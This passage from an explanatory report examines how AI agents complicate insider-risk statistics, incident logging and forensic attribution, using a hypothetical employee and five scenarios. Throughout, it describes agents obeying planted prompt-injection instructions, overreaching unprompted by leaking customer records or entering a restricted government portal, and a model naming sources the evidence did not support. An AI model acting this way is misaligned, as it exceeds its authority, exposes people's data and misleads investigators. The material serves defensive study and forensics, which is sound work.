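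Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which DTEX sponsored, draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. That is about 25 people at each, which is better than relying on one executive's impression. The report analyses 7,490 incidents and attributes 53% to negligent employees, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. It has no AI category, so a leak by an agent has to be counted under one of these three.

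Ponemon's sample includes only organisations that had already had a material insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are among companies in general. IBM's latest breach study has the same limitation, since all 602 organisations it covered had suffered breaches, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

The technical publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, mostly about their worries. As Markovic reports in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026), 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and 11% named prompt injection. The respondents' top worry about agents was that they would have excessive permissions or no obvious owner.

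How much people worry about a threat is a poor guide to how often it occurs, even in this survey. In the past year, 55% of respondents had encountered AI-written phishing messages, but only a quarter listed them among their top concerns. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that people worry less about familiar threats. By the same reasoning, high concern about agents may partly reflect how new they are.

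O'Reilly also asked about behaviour. More than half of the respondents said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of respondents called this widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. The comprehensive policies may have helped, but companies that write them may also be more careful in other ways. The survey had only 209 respondents, so each of these groups was small.

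| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs at large companies | Any insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% | Security software |
| Gurucul | 725 IT and security professionals | Confirmed or suspected AI-related insider incidents | 54% | Insider-risk software |
| Ponemon Institute | 8,750 staff at 354 organisations with incidents | Cause of each incident | No AI group | Insider-risk software (DTEX) |
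| O'Reilly | 209 security professionals | Main AI worries | 49% named leaks through AI tools | Books and training |

The sponsors' interests are a reason for caution, but they don't explain all the differences. The consultancy PwC sells an insider-risk service, yet in its *Insider Risk* (2026) only 33% of the clients surveyed reported an insider-related incident in the past 12 months. The figure was 90% in Gurucul's survey and 98% in Trellix's (587 of 600). Differences in companies' honesty or luck can't account for so large a gap. More likely, the surveys reached different people, who had different ideas of what counts as an incident. For example, a security analyst may count a misaddressed email as an incident, while a finance director may consider it only a nuisance.

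### How many companies call agents insiders

Surveys differ in how strongly they support the view that an AI agent is an insider. Trellix's figure of 78% looks like strong support, but in Gurucul's survey, 45% classified AI copilots and generative AI tools as an insider risk. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that 19% in Ponemon's survey classified agents as equivalent to human insiders.

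The two surveys' questions differ too much for their results to show a trend, even though Ponemon finished its interviews in September 2025 and Trellix's results appeared in October 2026. A company that monitors its agents' accounts under its insider-risk programme could truthfully say yes to Trellix and still tell Ponemon that it doesn't consider an agent equivalent to an employee. Trellix's question also covers machine identities, so a company might say yes only because it monitors accounts such as the one its nightly backup program uses.

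DTEX presents its 19% figure as a problem, in a release that also promotes its monitoring software. A vendor can use a low figure to argue that customers aren't ready for the danger as easily as it can use a figure like 95% to argue that the danger has arrived.

A definition may also have little effect on what a company does. In Trellix's survey, 52% of companies had not implemented an insider-risk strategy. If that figure and the 78% both cover all 600 companies, at least 30% of them include agents in their definition of insider risk but have not implemented a strategy for it.

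### What an incident costs

Ponemon puts the average annual cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million per organisation, up from $17.4 million a year earlier. It gets this total by multiplying the average number of incidents by their average cost. For malicious insiders, 6.3 incidents a year at $742,125 each come to about $4.7 million. At one point, Ponemon's summary gives this $4.7 million as the average cost "per" malicious incident, but it is the annual cost.

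Carrier Management (2026) cites IBM's 2025 estimate that a single malicious insider incident costs $4.92 million, more than six times Ponemon's average. IBM studies data breaches, while Ponemon counts any insider event that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems, so its average includes many smaller incidents.

Some published figures are hard to believe. An article on longform.social reports a survey by the email-security company Mimecast, in which organisations had an average of six insider-driven incidents a month at an estimated $13.1 million each. That comes to about $943 million a year for an average organisation.

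Even Ponemon's figures are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 7,490 incidents by 354 organisations gives about 21 per organisation, while DTEX reports an average of 25.4.

None of these figures shows whether agents make incidents more expensive. DTEX names unapproved AI tools as a main driver of a 17% rise in the cost of negligence. To test that claim, Ponemon would have to compare negligent incidents that involved AI with those that didn't, but its three groups don't separate them.

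### Verizon's count of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is based on incident records instead of opinions. Nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces, supplied more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Over 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data.

People inside the organisation were involved in 12% of the breaches, mostly through mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, just under 4% of the total, down from nearly 8% two years earlier. Verizon attributes some of that fall to changes in who contributes data, so misuse may not have become rarer. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when an employee emails company files home to keep working. Trellix's respondents could have called that employee careless or deliberate,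 which may be one reason their 29% is hard to compare with other figures.

Verizon classifies incidents with a public vocabulary called VERIS. It divides those responsible into external, internal and partner (a supplier, for example), with no category for an AI agent. A breach would fall into the same category whether Ruth or her agent sent the records.

The report's data on AI come from other sources. One is Anthropic's record of 793 users who broke its rules by seeking help with cyberattacks. Another is software that detects employees sending company data to places it shouldn't go. The use of unapproved AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action this software detected in 2025, with a share four times as large as the year before. Verizon doesn't count these policy violations as breaches.

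Data from counted events can still be described incorrectly. According to Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. In the full report, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use any AI on company devices, "authorized or not".

VERIS would be fairly easy to extend to agents. It allows several actors and actions in one incident, so an analyst could record both Ruth and her agent. The VERIS maintainers also keep the permitted values in a separate file from the main scheme, so they could add a value for agents without redesigning the scheme. Its rule for partners is useful too. A supplier counts as an actor only if it initiated the incident, not if an attacker went through it. If the same rule applied to agents, Ruth would be the actor when she orders a theft, and the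 outsider would be the actor when he plants an instruction. The rule would be less helpful with overreach, since nobody intended the leak.

CERT's insider-risk team has a more specialised format, the Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard. GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection* describes it as a way to store and share case records. Some of the standard is worded as if the insider acts directly. CMU SEI, CERT's parent institute, publishes a list of outcomes in which "Data Read" means that the insider read the organisation's data. If Ruth's agent searched 4,000 records and she saw only a summary, two analysts could fill in that entry differently.

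### What a usable rate would need

To calculate a usable rate, companies would need a shared definition of an agent incident. They could reasonably count an incident only if the agent itself took a harmful step, such as opening, changing or sending data without permission. This rule would include all five versions of Ruth's Tuesday evening and exclude the Drift theft. Companies would also have to agree on the smallest event worth recording, because otherwise those with more diligent staff would record more incidents and appear to have worse agents.

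The rate also needs a denominator. Suppose 500 of a company's employees use agents and have 6 leaks through them in a year, or 12 per 1,000 users. The next year 1,500 employees use agents and have 12 leaks. The number of leaks has doubled, but the rate has fallen to 8 per 1,000. A survey that reported only the number of incidents, or the share of companies with at least one, would make agents look more dangerous even though leaks per user had fallen. In Verizon's figures, regular users of AI rose from 15% to 45% of employees in a year, which probably explains part of the increase in violations. Tasks completed might be a better denominator than users, since one employee may give an agent two tasks a week and another two hundred.

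Finally, each record needs a field for who instructed the agent to take the harmful step. The table shows how much information that would add to a field that only offers a choice between a person and AI.

| Case | Likely answer to "person or AI?" | Who instructed the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate direction | Either | The employee |
| Careless delegation | Either | The employee, in vague terms |
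| Account takeover | Unclear | An outsider using the employee's login |
| Planted instructions | Probably AI | An outsider, through text the agent read |
| Unprompted overreach | Probably AI | Nobody |

The field doesn't record motive, so a programme would still need its existing labels to separate theft from carelessness. The field would also need an "unknown" option, separate from "nobody". Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, which is sensible if the known cases resemble the rest. In cases involving agents they may not, because an order typed into an approved tool is easier to find than an instruction hidden in a deleted email.

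Suppose companies record 100 agent incidents and can establish who gave the instruction in only 40 of them. An employee gave it in 30 of those 40. A headline could put the employees' share at 75%, but their share across all 100 incidents could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

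## Can investigators tell the employee, an attacker and the agent apart?

Whether investigators file an incident under "the employee", "an outsider", "nobody" or "unknown" depends on the records the company kept. Suppose Ruth's employer has only one log entry, which records that the user Ruth opened the customer file at 18:42 on Tuesday. Ruth may have opened it herself to look up a phone number. She may have told her agent to steal it, or given the agent a vague request. A criminal with her password may have directed the agent, a planted email may have steered it, or the agent may have opened the file unprompted.

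The entry fits all of these because systems often log an agent's action exactly as they would log the user's own, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* (July 2025) describes company leaders asking whether an employee or an agent is doing a given task. If the agent had its own identifier, as NIST's specialists recommend, the log would show that Ruth's agent opened the file. That would rule out Ruth working by hand, but all five agent cases would remain possible.

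### Adding one record at a time

The table follows an imagined investigation in which the records happen to be complete and clear.

| Record | What it shows | Cases still possible |
|---|---|---|
| File log | Ruth's agent opened the customer file at 18:42 | All five |
| Login and device | Ruth signed in on her own laptop with a security key, and was in the office | All except account takeover |
| Permission | At 18:00 she lent the agent all her access for a renewal note | The same four |
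| Instruction | She asked for the number of renewals per quarter, and nothing else | Planted instructions, unprompted overreach |
| Content the agent read | No email or document contained an instruction to the agent | Unprompted overreach |
| Later actions | The agent attached the records to the note; Ruth reported the leak the next morning | Unprompted overreach |

Real records are seldom this clear. A familiar laptop makes account takeover unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since the malicious code in the Nx theft ran on developers' own machines and started their agents there. An unfamiliar device may only mean that Ruth bought a new phone.

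The laptop can also show whether a person or a program performed an action. In its tests of Claude Cowork, DTEX found that the process tree, a record of which program started which, often reveals the agent behind an action. Websites can sometimes detect an agent by how it types. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that some browsing agents fill in a text field all at once, while others type with milliseconds or less between keystrokes. But neither kind of evidence shows who instructed the agent.

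The permission record doesn't rule out any case in the table, but investigators can use it to find which instruction to read. Suppose Ruth had given the agent two tasks at 18:00, the renewal note and the trade-fair invitations. An ordinary log would show files opened and emails sent, but not which task each action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that no analysis can reliably recover this afterwards. If nothing in the log depends on the task, two different ways of dividing the actions between tasks produce the same log. The company therefore has to record which task each action belongs to when the agent acts.

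Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and their tools that labels each action with the permission that allowed it. In a small trial, this added 247 bytes of storage per action, or about 250 megabytes for a million actions, and delayed 95% of actions by less than a third of a millisecond. They expect more overhead in a large company, and they work for Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, but even ten times as much storage would be cheap.

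The link is easier to lose when agents pass work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log records which agent fetched sensitive data but not which agent assigned the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "attribution gap" and cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

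### Whose instruction was it?

CyberScoop reports that a company that doesn't record prompts may be unable to tell whether an agent went out of control or followed a malicious instruction. Even in a full transcript, the label "user" can mislead. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the files that the personal agent OpenClaw leaves on a computer. When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can record the instruction as a message from the user. OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs with no recent message from anybody. An investigator therefore has to trace each instruction back to a person, a schedule or another agent.

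To detect planted instructions, investigators need a different record, the text the agent read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a simple log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for this connection. It starts from the harmful action, such as the email with the customer records, and traces back to the user's preceding request. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each step to the information that prompted it and to mark the steps that the request didn't authorise. If the marked steps trace back to outside content, the tool attributes the action to a planted instruction. Otherwise, the agent may have misunderstood the task or made a mistake.

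Yao and colleagues tested the tool on logs of 600 successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls. It detected 97% of the attacks and found the exact line where the malicious text entered in 94%. They also checked 100 logs without attacks, in which the agent had strayed from the request on its own in 25 of 394 steps, but they didn't run the full trace on those logs. The results therefore don't show how often the tool would misclassify the agent's own mistake as an outsider's attack. Ruth's employer would need to know that error rate before using the tool to choose between planted instructions and overreach.

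The tool also relies on the agent's reasoning, which may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that the developers of some leading models supply only summaries of it, and they cite research in which models often left out what had influenced their answers. OpenClaw also doesn't save the full text given to its model at each moment. A company that wants to investigate planted instructions should therefore keep copies of the emails and documents as the agent read them.

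Investigators could have an AI model read these logs, but it may name a source that the evidence doesn't establish. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records from agents in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their sources by labels such as "in-3", and in some tests the researchers withheld the table that linked labels to documents. In 28 cases, the evidence was insufficient without that table, and the correct answer was to say so. Claude Sonnet, one of the two models tested, named a source in 26 of them.

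In 22 of those 26, Sonnet's answer matched the full record. A manager who checked these answers against the truth would have been impressed, but Ruth could fairly object if her employer dismissed her because of a lucky guess. Both models did better when they had the table, so companies should preserve it along with the documents.

### Running the incident again

Finding a malicious email in Ruth's mailbox doesn't prove that her agent obeyed it, because the agent might have attached the records anyway. Investigators can check by rebuilding the situation twice, once with the email and once without it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for 96 reported incidents, changing only the cause given in each report.

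One of these incidents was an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare portal. In the rebuilt version, five models used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions when the cause blamed for the incident was present, and in none of 30 sessions when it was absent. Across all the incidents, each model repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause and in at most 1% without it.

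Ruth's employer could run a copy of her agent 30 times with the email in the mailbox and 30 times without it. If the agent sends the records out in 12 runs with the email and none without, the email is the likely cause. If it sends them out in 12 runs of each kind, it would probably have overshared without any outsider. The employer's choices may have contributed in both cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats incidents as chains of causes, which can run from how a company set up an agent to the agent's own errors.

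Replaying a request shows one way the agent could have acted, but it may have acted differently during the incident. When Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same request for a reminder more than once, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing tasks. The developer may also have updated the model since the incident.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that how confident an investigator can be depends on what the investigator can access. A company using somebody else's model has the logs and prompts but can't inspect the model, so they expect it to find only a probable explanation. The developer can go further by examining the model and its training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can conclude the least.

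Past cases suggest that an investigator with no other evidence should suspect a mistake by the agent before a planted email. Of 72 incidents that Wang and colleagues classed as real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two involved planted instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists the model as a cause in 168 of 290 reports and prompt injection in 21.

These figures don't help investigators tell a faulty agent from a dishonest employee, because Wang and colleagues excluded incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner. They also found a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated the deletion and blamed human error.

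### When normal behaviour changes

All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the leak. Many insider-risk programmes use **behavioural baselines**, which are models of how each person usually works, to look for suspicious activity. Software learns when Ruth logs in, which folders she opens and how much she downloads, and alerts an analyst when she departs from that pattern.

Baselines were already hard to maintain before agents arrived. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that each user's habits shift over time and that a model trained at one company rarely works at another. Both fixed rules and learned models still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

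Agents can cause software that compares activity with a baseline to raise false alarms or miss real thefts. If Ruth usually opens 20 files a day and her new agent opens 300, the software may flag honest work. After a few months it may treat 300 as normal, and a theft of 200 files will no longer stand out. DTEX found that Cowork leaves a consistent technical pattern, which makes it easy to recognise. But where a company has approved Cowork, the same pattern appears during ordinary work and adds to the activity investigators have to sort through.

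Separate baselines for Ruth and her agent would help. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* suggests signs that a machine is working alone, such as bursts of file activity that no person triggered. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because their objectives are programmed. That seems right for an agent that matches invoices every morning, but less so for one that gets a different request from Ruth every hour.

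### Five thieves among 10,000 employees

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are stealing data this month, and its software flags 90% of thieves. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,995 employees whom the software also flags.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 5% false-alarm rate |
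|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Other employees flagged | About 100 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that point to a thief | 4.3%, or 1 in 23 | 0.9%, or 1 in 112 |
| Analysts' time at 30 minutes per alert | 52 hours | 252 hours |

If new agents pushed the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the software would flag as many thieves as before, but analysts would need nearly five times as long to find them. Even a detector that flagged all five thieves would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0% at the 5% rate. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.045%, which means flagging only four or five innocent people a month.

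A second kind of record, the instruction behind each alert, can help more. Suppose analysts read the instructions for all 500 or so alerts and clear 95% of the innocent employees, but also mistakenly clear 10% of the thieves. About 25 innocent employees and four thieves remain, so roughly one in seven of the remaining alerts involves a thief.

The calculation counts only malicious employees. If a planted email made Ruth's agent leak company data, the calculation would treat an alert on her account as a false alarm, even though the leak was real. Analysts who close the alert as soon as they have cleared Ruth will miss the leak.

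### What an instruction proves about intent

Suppose the record contains a request to send the customer list, with prices, to Ruth's private address. The request shows what the writer wanted the agent to do, but not why. Ruth may have planned to work on the list at home, which would break the rules but would not be theft for a competitor. Her job offer and what she did with the list afterwards are better evidence of motive, so the insider-risk team still needs to look for the same human signs it always has.

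Prompts can still help investigators when other evidence is limited. DTEX describes an investigation in which no direct technical evidence linked the insider to activity on a server. The insider's AI conversations supplied the missing context and became a turning point. DTEX gives too little detail for an outsider to judge how strong the conversations were as evidence.

Vague instructions prove much less. "Send the mailing firm whatever it needs" could come from a careless employee or from one who knows exactly what the agent will send. In the dice experiments, people cheated more when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie. An investigator would want to know whether Ruth saw the result and what she did next. The transcript alone may not show this. Gruber and Hilgert found that it can contain reasoning and tool activity that OpenClaw never showed the user, so a line recording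 that the agent attached customer records doesn't prove that Ruth knew.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting an agent's actions into four groups: directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, and indeterminate. The indeterminate group is useful because it lets an investigator stop without accusing anybody. But Ruth's theft and the criminal's use of her account would both be "directly instructed", so investigators must separately establish who gave the instructions.

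Investigators will find it difficult to identify who wrote a prompt if several people share an account. When three salespeople use the same login for one agent, any of them could have written the prompt, as could somebody else with the password. Messages sent to OpenClaw through Telegram include the sender's name and account number, which reduces the number of possible writers, though another person may have been using the phone. Giving each person a separate login would remove much of the doubt.

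DTEX's 2025 advisory groups malicious insiders and outsiders with stolen accounts under one profile "for simplicity". Grouping them is reasonable while analysts are searching for suspicious activity, but it would be a serious mistake when the company is deciding whether to dismiss Ruth. Mishra and Sharad similarly distinguish authority from intent when they describe their own records. An action that follows a planted email is still labelled with Ruth's permission, but the label identifies the authority the agent used and doesn't show what Ruth intended.

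### How much an employer may record

Recording every prompt would help with many of these questions, but prompts can reveal a great deal about an employee. Ruth might ask her agent to reschedule a hospital appointment, or to help her word a complaint about her manager. Pogorelec reports that 46% of security chiefs in the Trellix survey named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier.

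Laws on monitoring employees differ from place to place. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what they need for their purpose. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff. New York State requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email or internet use.

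In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had not adequately protected the privacy of a man whose employer had read his private chats on a work account. It told national courts to ask whether the employer had given advance warning, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The case predates office agents, but all three questions apply naturally to a log of prompts.

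Some companies may be recording prompts without having decided to. DTEX's advisory on endpoints (employees' computers) describes a way of running OpenClaw that puts the user's full message in the technical data that monitoring software collects. An employer should check for this before telling staff that nobody stores their prompts.

Mishra and Sharad's gateway keeps a less intrusive record, which includes the time, person, agent, tool, kind of action and permission, but not the prompt or the contents of files. From this, Ruth's employer could learn which files the agent opened and whether it sent anything outside. Without the prompt, the employer often couldn't tell careless delegation, where the request was vague, from overreach, where the agent exceeded a clear request.

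As a compromise, the company could encrypt stored prompts and open them only for a specific incident, with approval from its lawyers or human resources and a record of who read what. It would also have to decide how long to keep them. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, which is too soon for a leak noticed the following week. Thirty days would be long enough for that leak, but not for a theft discovered three months later, when Ruth's old customers start hearing from her new employer. A year would be long enough for both, but the company would then be storing a year of private requests from every colleague who did nothing wrong.

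## How the proposed labels and frameworks sort the same cases

Even if Ruth's employer kept its records long enough and the investigators agree that her agent attached the customer list without being told to, they still have to enter a type on the incident form. Security companies and researchers have proposed new names for such incidents, and a few have built whole classification schemes. A name helps the investigators if people elsewhere use it for the same thing and if it affects what the company does next. People already use several of the new names in different ways.

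### One label, several meanings

The label "synthetic insider" causes the most confusion. *The New Insider*, an article on the technology site Techstrong, uses it for outsiders who use deepfakes and cloned voices to pass as insiders. The Next Web's *The 'synthetic insider'* applies it to fraudulent hires as well. Its clearest example is the North Korean scheme in which, according to the US government, operatives used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. The two uses differ because a fraudulent hire gets real access to company systems, while an outsider using a cloned voice may never have any.

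*Synthetic Insider*, a glossary entry from NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in non-human identities, gives the term almost the opposite meaning. It defines the insider as a legitimate AI agent that somebody has manipulated into doing harm, so Ruth's agent would qualify when it obeyed the planted email. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists "synthetic insider threats" among the risks specific to agentic AI and traces them to the agents' autonomy, which is closer to overreach. A company that searched shared incident records for synthetic insiders could therefore find job fraud, voice cloning, prompt injection and software that overstepped, and checking applicants' passports more carefully would help only with the job fraud.

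"Agentic insider" has a similar problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, by Kexin Chu of the University of Connecticut, introduced "agentic insider threat" in April 2026 for an agent whose training left it with subtly wrong goals, with no adversary involved. The survey excludes people who misuse AI, so it doesn't cover Ruth the thief. Three months later, Bill Udell used "agentic insider" in Security Magazine for agents that hold credentials and access, which describes almost any office agent, however well trained.

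Chu's definition is also hard to apply. It covers agents that drift from their intended behaviour over many sessions, and agents with a dormant flaw that a particular trigger sets off. Long-term monitoring can catch the drift, but it can't detect the dormant flaw until the trigger appears. Somebody has usually planted a hidden trigger deliberately, so these cases often involve an adversary after all. Ruth's employer can't inspect the model, so it couldn't establish that training was the cause.

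Vendors tend to choose broader terms. *The Rise of the 'Non-Human Insider'* (Kron, 2026), written for the security-training company KnowBe4, counts any machine identity with legitimate access as an insider, including service accounts and bots. That would cover even the nightly backup program. Vectra AI's *In the AI Era, Insider Threats Are Not Just Human, They’re Artificial* limits "artificial insider" to systems that can act independently, which probably excludes the backup program. Martin and Mercer use "AI insider" more narrowly, for systems that betray the trust an organisation has placed in them.

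The term "non-human insider" appears in the abstract of RSAC's *The Insider Isn’t Human* (2026), a talk at a large security conference, and in Exabeam's *The Insider Isn’t Human* (2026), a webinar by a company that sells behaviour-monitoring software. The two have the same title and almost the same subtitle, so they are probably one presentation given twice, and the term may look better established than it is.

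In *The Autonomous Insider* (2026), Exabeam strategist Gabrielle Hempel uses the narrowest of the vendors' terms. She defines an autonomous insider as an authorised agent that causes harm by its own decision, with no attacker involved.

| Label | Used by | What it names | Ruth's cases that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic insider | *The New Insider*; The Next Web, 2026 | An outsider who passes as staff with the help of AI | None |
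| Synthetic insider | NHI Mgmt Group, June 2026 | A legitimate agent that somebody has manipulated | Planted instructions |
| Synthetic insider | Lazer and colleagues, January 2026 | A risk that comes from agents' autonomy | Unprompted overreach |
| Agentic insider threat | Chu, April 2026 | An agent with a flaw from training | Unprompted overreach, if training caused it |
| Agentic insider | Udell, July 2026 | An agent with credentials and access | All five |
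| Non-human insider | Kron, August 2026 | Any machine identity with legitimate access | All five |
| Artificial insider | Vectra AI | A non-human entity with access that can act independently | All five |
| Autonomous insider | Hempel, August 2026 | An authorised agent that does harm by its own decision | Unprompted overreach |

The labels that cover all five cases may persuade a board to pay for controls on agents, but they can't help an investigator sort incidents, because Ruth's theft and the planted email would get the same label.

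### Hempel's argument against "accidental"

CISA and CERT both count accidents as insider threats, so an agent that overshares might count as an accidental insider. Hempel calls that comparison useful but incomplete. An accidental insider makes an error, such as sending a file to the wrong person, while an agent weighs the available information, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses again. In Hempel's main example, a security agent sees activity that looks malicious and cuts off a critical production system. The agent reasoned its way to each step, but nobody at the company wanted the outcome.

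This doesn't separate agents from people as well as Hempel suggests. Suppose Ruth had a keen human assistant who attached the customer records because the partner company might find them useful. The assistant would also have chosen the attachment, and most programmes would still classify the leak as unintentional.

Hempel's practical advice is more convincing. Companies already limit what an agent can access, and Hempel wants them to also limit how much it may decide and to list the decisions each agent can make alone. Ruth's agent might be free to choose the wording of the note but not what to attach to it. A careless employee would get training instead, so the label does affect the choice of remedy.

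Hempel also asks whether the agent stayed within its authority, a question borrowed from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An incident form could include this question without calling anything an insider.

### DTEX's four patterns

DTEX says the old framework of negligence, compromise and malice "still matters" but is no longer sufficient. Its alternative combines the state of the person with the state of the agent:

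- **Collusion:** a malicious person uses a malicious or manipulated agent.
- **Adversarial use:** a malicious person uses an ordinary agent.
- **Compromised agent:** a well-meaning person relies on an agent that somebody has manipulated, for example by prompt injection.
- **Misaligned normal use:** neither means harm, but broad permissions or weak controls let a mistake spread.

Every pattern in this scheme describes a person as well as an agent, so Ruth's theft counts as adversarial use and her role isn't obscured by an "AI insider" heading. Planted instructions also have a clear category, which they lacked under the three old labels.

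The response to a compromised agent is also fairly clear. DTEX warns about agents that combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Ruth's agent had all three when it read the planted email, and her employer could remove any one of them.

The other patterns are less precise. The criminal who used Ruth's login is a malicious person with an ordinary agent, so that case also seems to be adversarial use. But the company should help Ruth in that case and discipline her when she is the malicious person. Careless delegation and overreach both fall under misaligned normal use, although clearer instructions from Ruth would fix only careless delegation. DTEX expects some of the most consequential incidents to start in that pattern, which is a good reason to divide it further.

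"Collusion" is also a risky word, because in CISA's list it means that an insider works with an outsider, while Lazer and colleagues use it for agents that coordinate with one another. But DTEX's collusion pattern does cover a situation missing from Ruth's five cases. Suppose Ruth hides an instruction in a shared spreadsheet, and a colleague's agent reads it and sends her the salary file. This is collusion on Ruth's side, because she is a malicious person using a manipulated agent. Her colleague is a well-meaning person relying on the same agent, which fits the compromised agent pattern. The incident therefore fits two patterns, and the form needs room for both employees.

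### Exabeam's extension of the CERT framework

Exabeam's *Modernizing the CERT Insider Threat Framework for the Agentic Enterprise*, a white paper from June 2026, keeps the familiar subjects of insider-risk work: malicious employees, negligent users, privilege misuse, stolen credentials and contractors. It then adds five for software:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous AI agents
- machine identities
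- coordination between agents
- automation pipelines driven by AI
- non-human entities with persistent access

These additions overlap heavily. An agent with its own permanent account is an AI agent, a machine identity and a non-human entity with persistent access. If analysts must choose one label for it, they will choose different ones. The list works better as a reminder of what to monitor than as a way to classify cases, and that seems to be its purpose.

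To illustrate the problem, the white paper describes an employee's approved assistant that has access to the company's chat, file storage, customer records and project tracker. Over several weeks, the assistant opens files outside the employee's usual range, works after hours and retrieves sensitive records from departments unconnected to the employee. Each request uses valid credentials, so a rule that checks one event at a time may not raise an alert. Software that compares weeks of activity could detect the change.

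The example is realistic, but it leaves out who wanted the records, so any of Ruth's five cases could fit it. Exabeam does want companies to track what people direct their agents to do, so its scheme includes the employee. But the new entries describe the software that acted, and an analyst who files this incident under "AI agents" still has to find out who wanted the records before deciding whether to call a lawyer or the IT department.

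Exabeam's writers describe the novelty of the threat from AI agents in different ways. Kirkwood (2025), in *The Rise of AI Agents*, wrote that "a new threat class" had emerged. The white paper says that insider risk has expanded and that CERT's guidance still applies. Two months later, Hempel called the autonomous insider a new risk category. These statements are compatible if the threat is new and the method of detecting it is old. The white paper and Hempel both recommend monitoring agents' behaviour, and Exabeam sells that kind of monitoring.

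### The Insider Threat Matrix

The Insider Threat Matrix is a free, public catalogue of what insiders do and how. *Framework for Mapping Insider Threat Launches* (Boyle, 2024) credits the idea to James Weston, who managed investigations at a telecommunications company, and Joshua Beaman, who founded the training company Security Blue Team. Weston's firm Forscie now maintains it. Proofpoint, one of its sponsors, counts more than 800 entries in five groups: motive, means, preparation, infringement and anti-forensics (hiding the traces).

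An investigator using the Matrix describes an incident with several entries rather than assigning it to a type. In Ruth's theft, the motive is the new job, the means is her access through the agent, the preparation is the request to compile the list, and the infringement is the email to her private address. If she then deleted that email from her sent folder, that would be anti-forensics. This description centres on Ruth and would be much the same if she had copied the list by hand.

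Other cases fit the structure less well. When an outsider plants an instruction, the motive belongs to someone who isn't an insider. When the agent overreaches, an investigator can record an infringement but no obvious motive, unless the agent's thoroughness counts as one.

Proofpoint describes the Matrix as covering insider risk "both human and synthetic", but ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, a sponsored post, says it doesn't yet cover agents entirely. That could change quickly, because practitioners can submit new entries for review by a small team of specialists. BriefGlance's *Above Security Backs Open Framework to Tackle AI Insider Threats* (2026) reports that the Matrix's first sponsorship, in April 2026, will help pay for its expansion. An entry for "directs an AI agent to collect files" would fit easily with the existing ones. An entry for an agent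 that acts unprompted would be a bigger change, because it would treat software as the insider.

Combining entries may also save analysts' time. Proofpoint says one customer had 97% fewer people to review when it looked for three to five related entries instead of single infringements. Proofpoint doesn't say whether any of the people no longer reviewed were thieves. This approach might easily miss overreach, since an agent that attaches the wrong file once may leave only one infringement.

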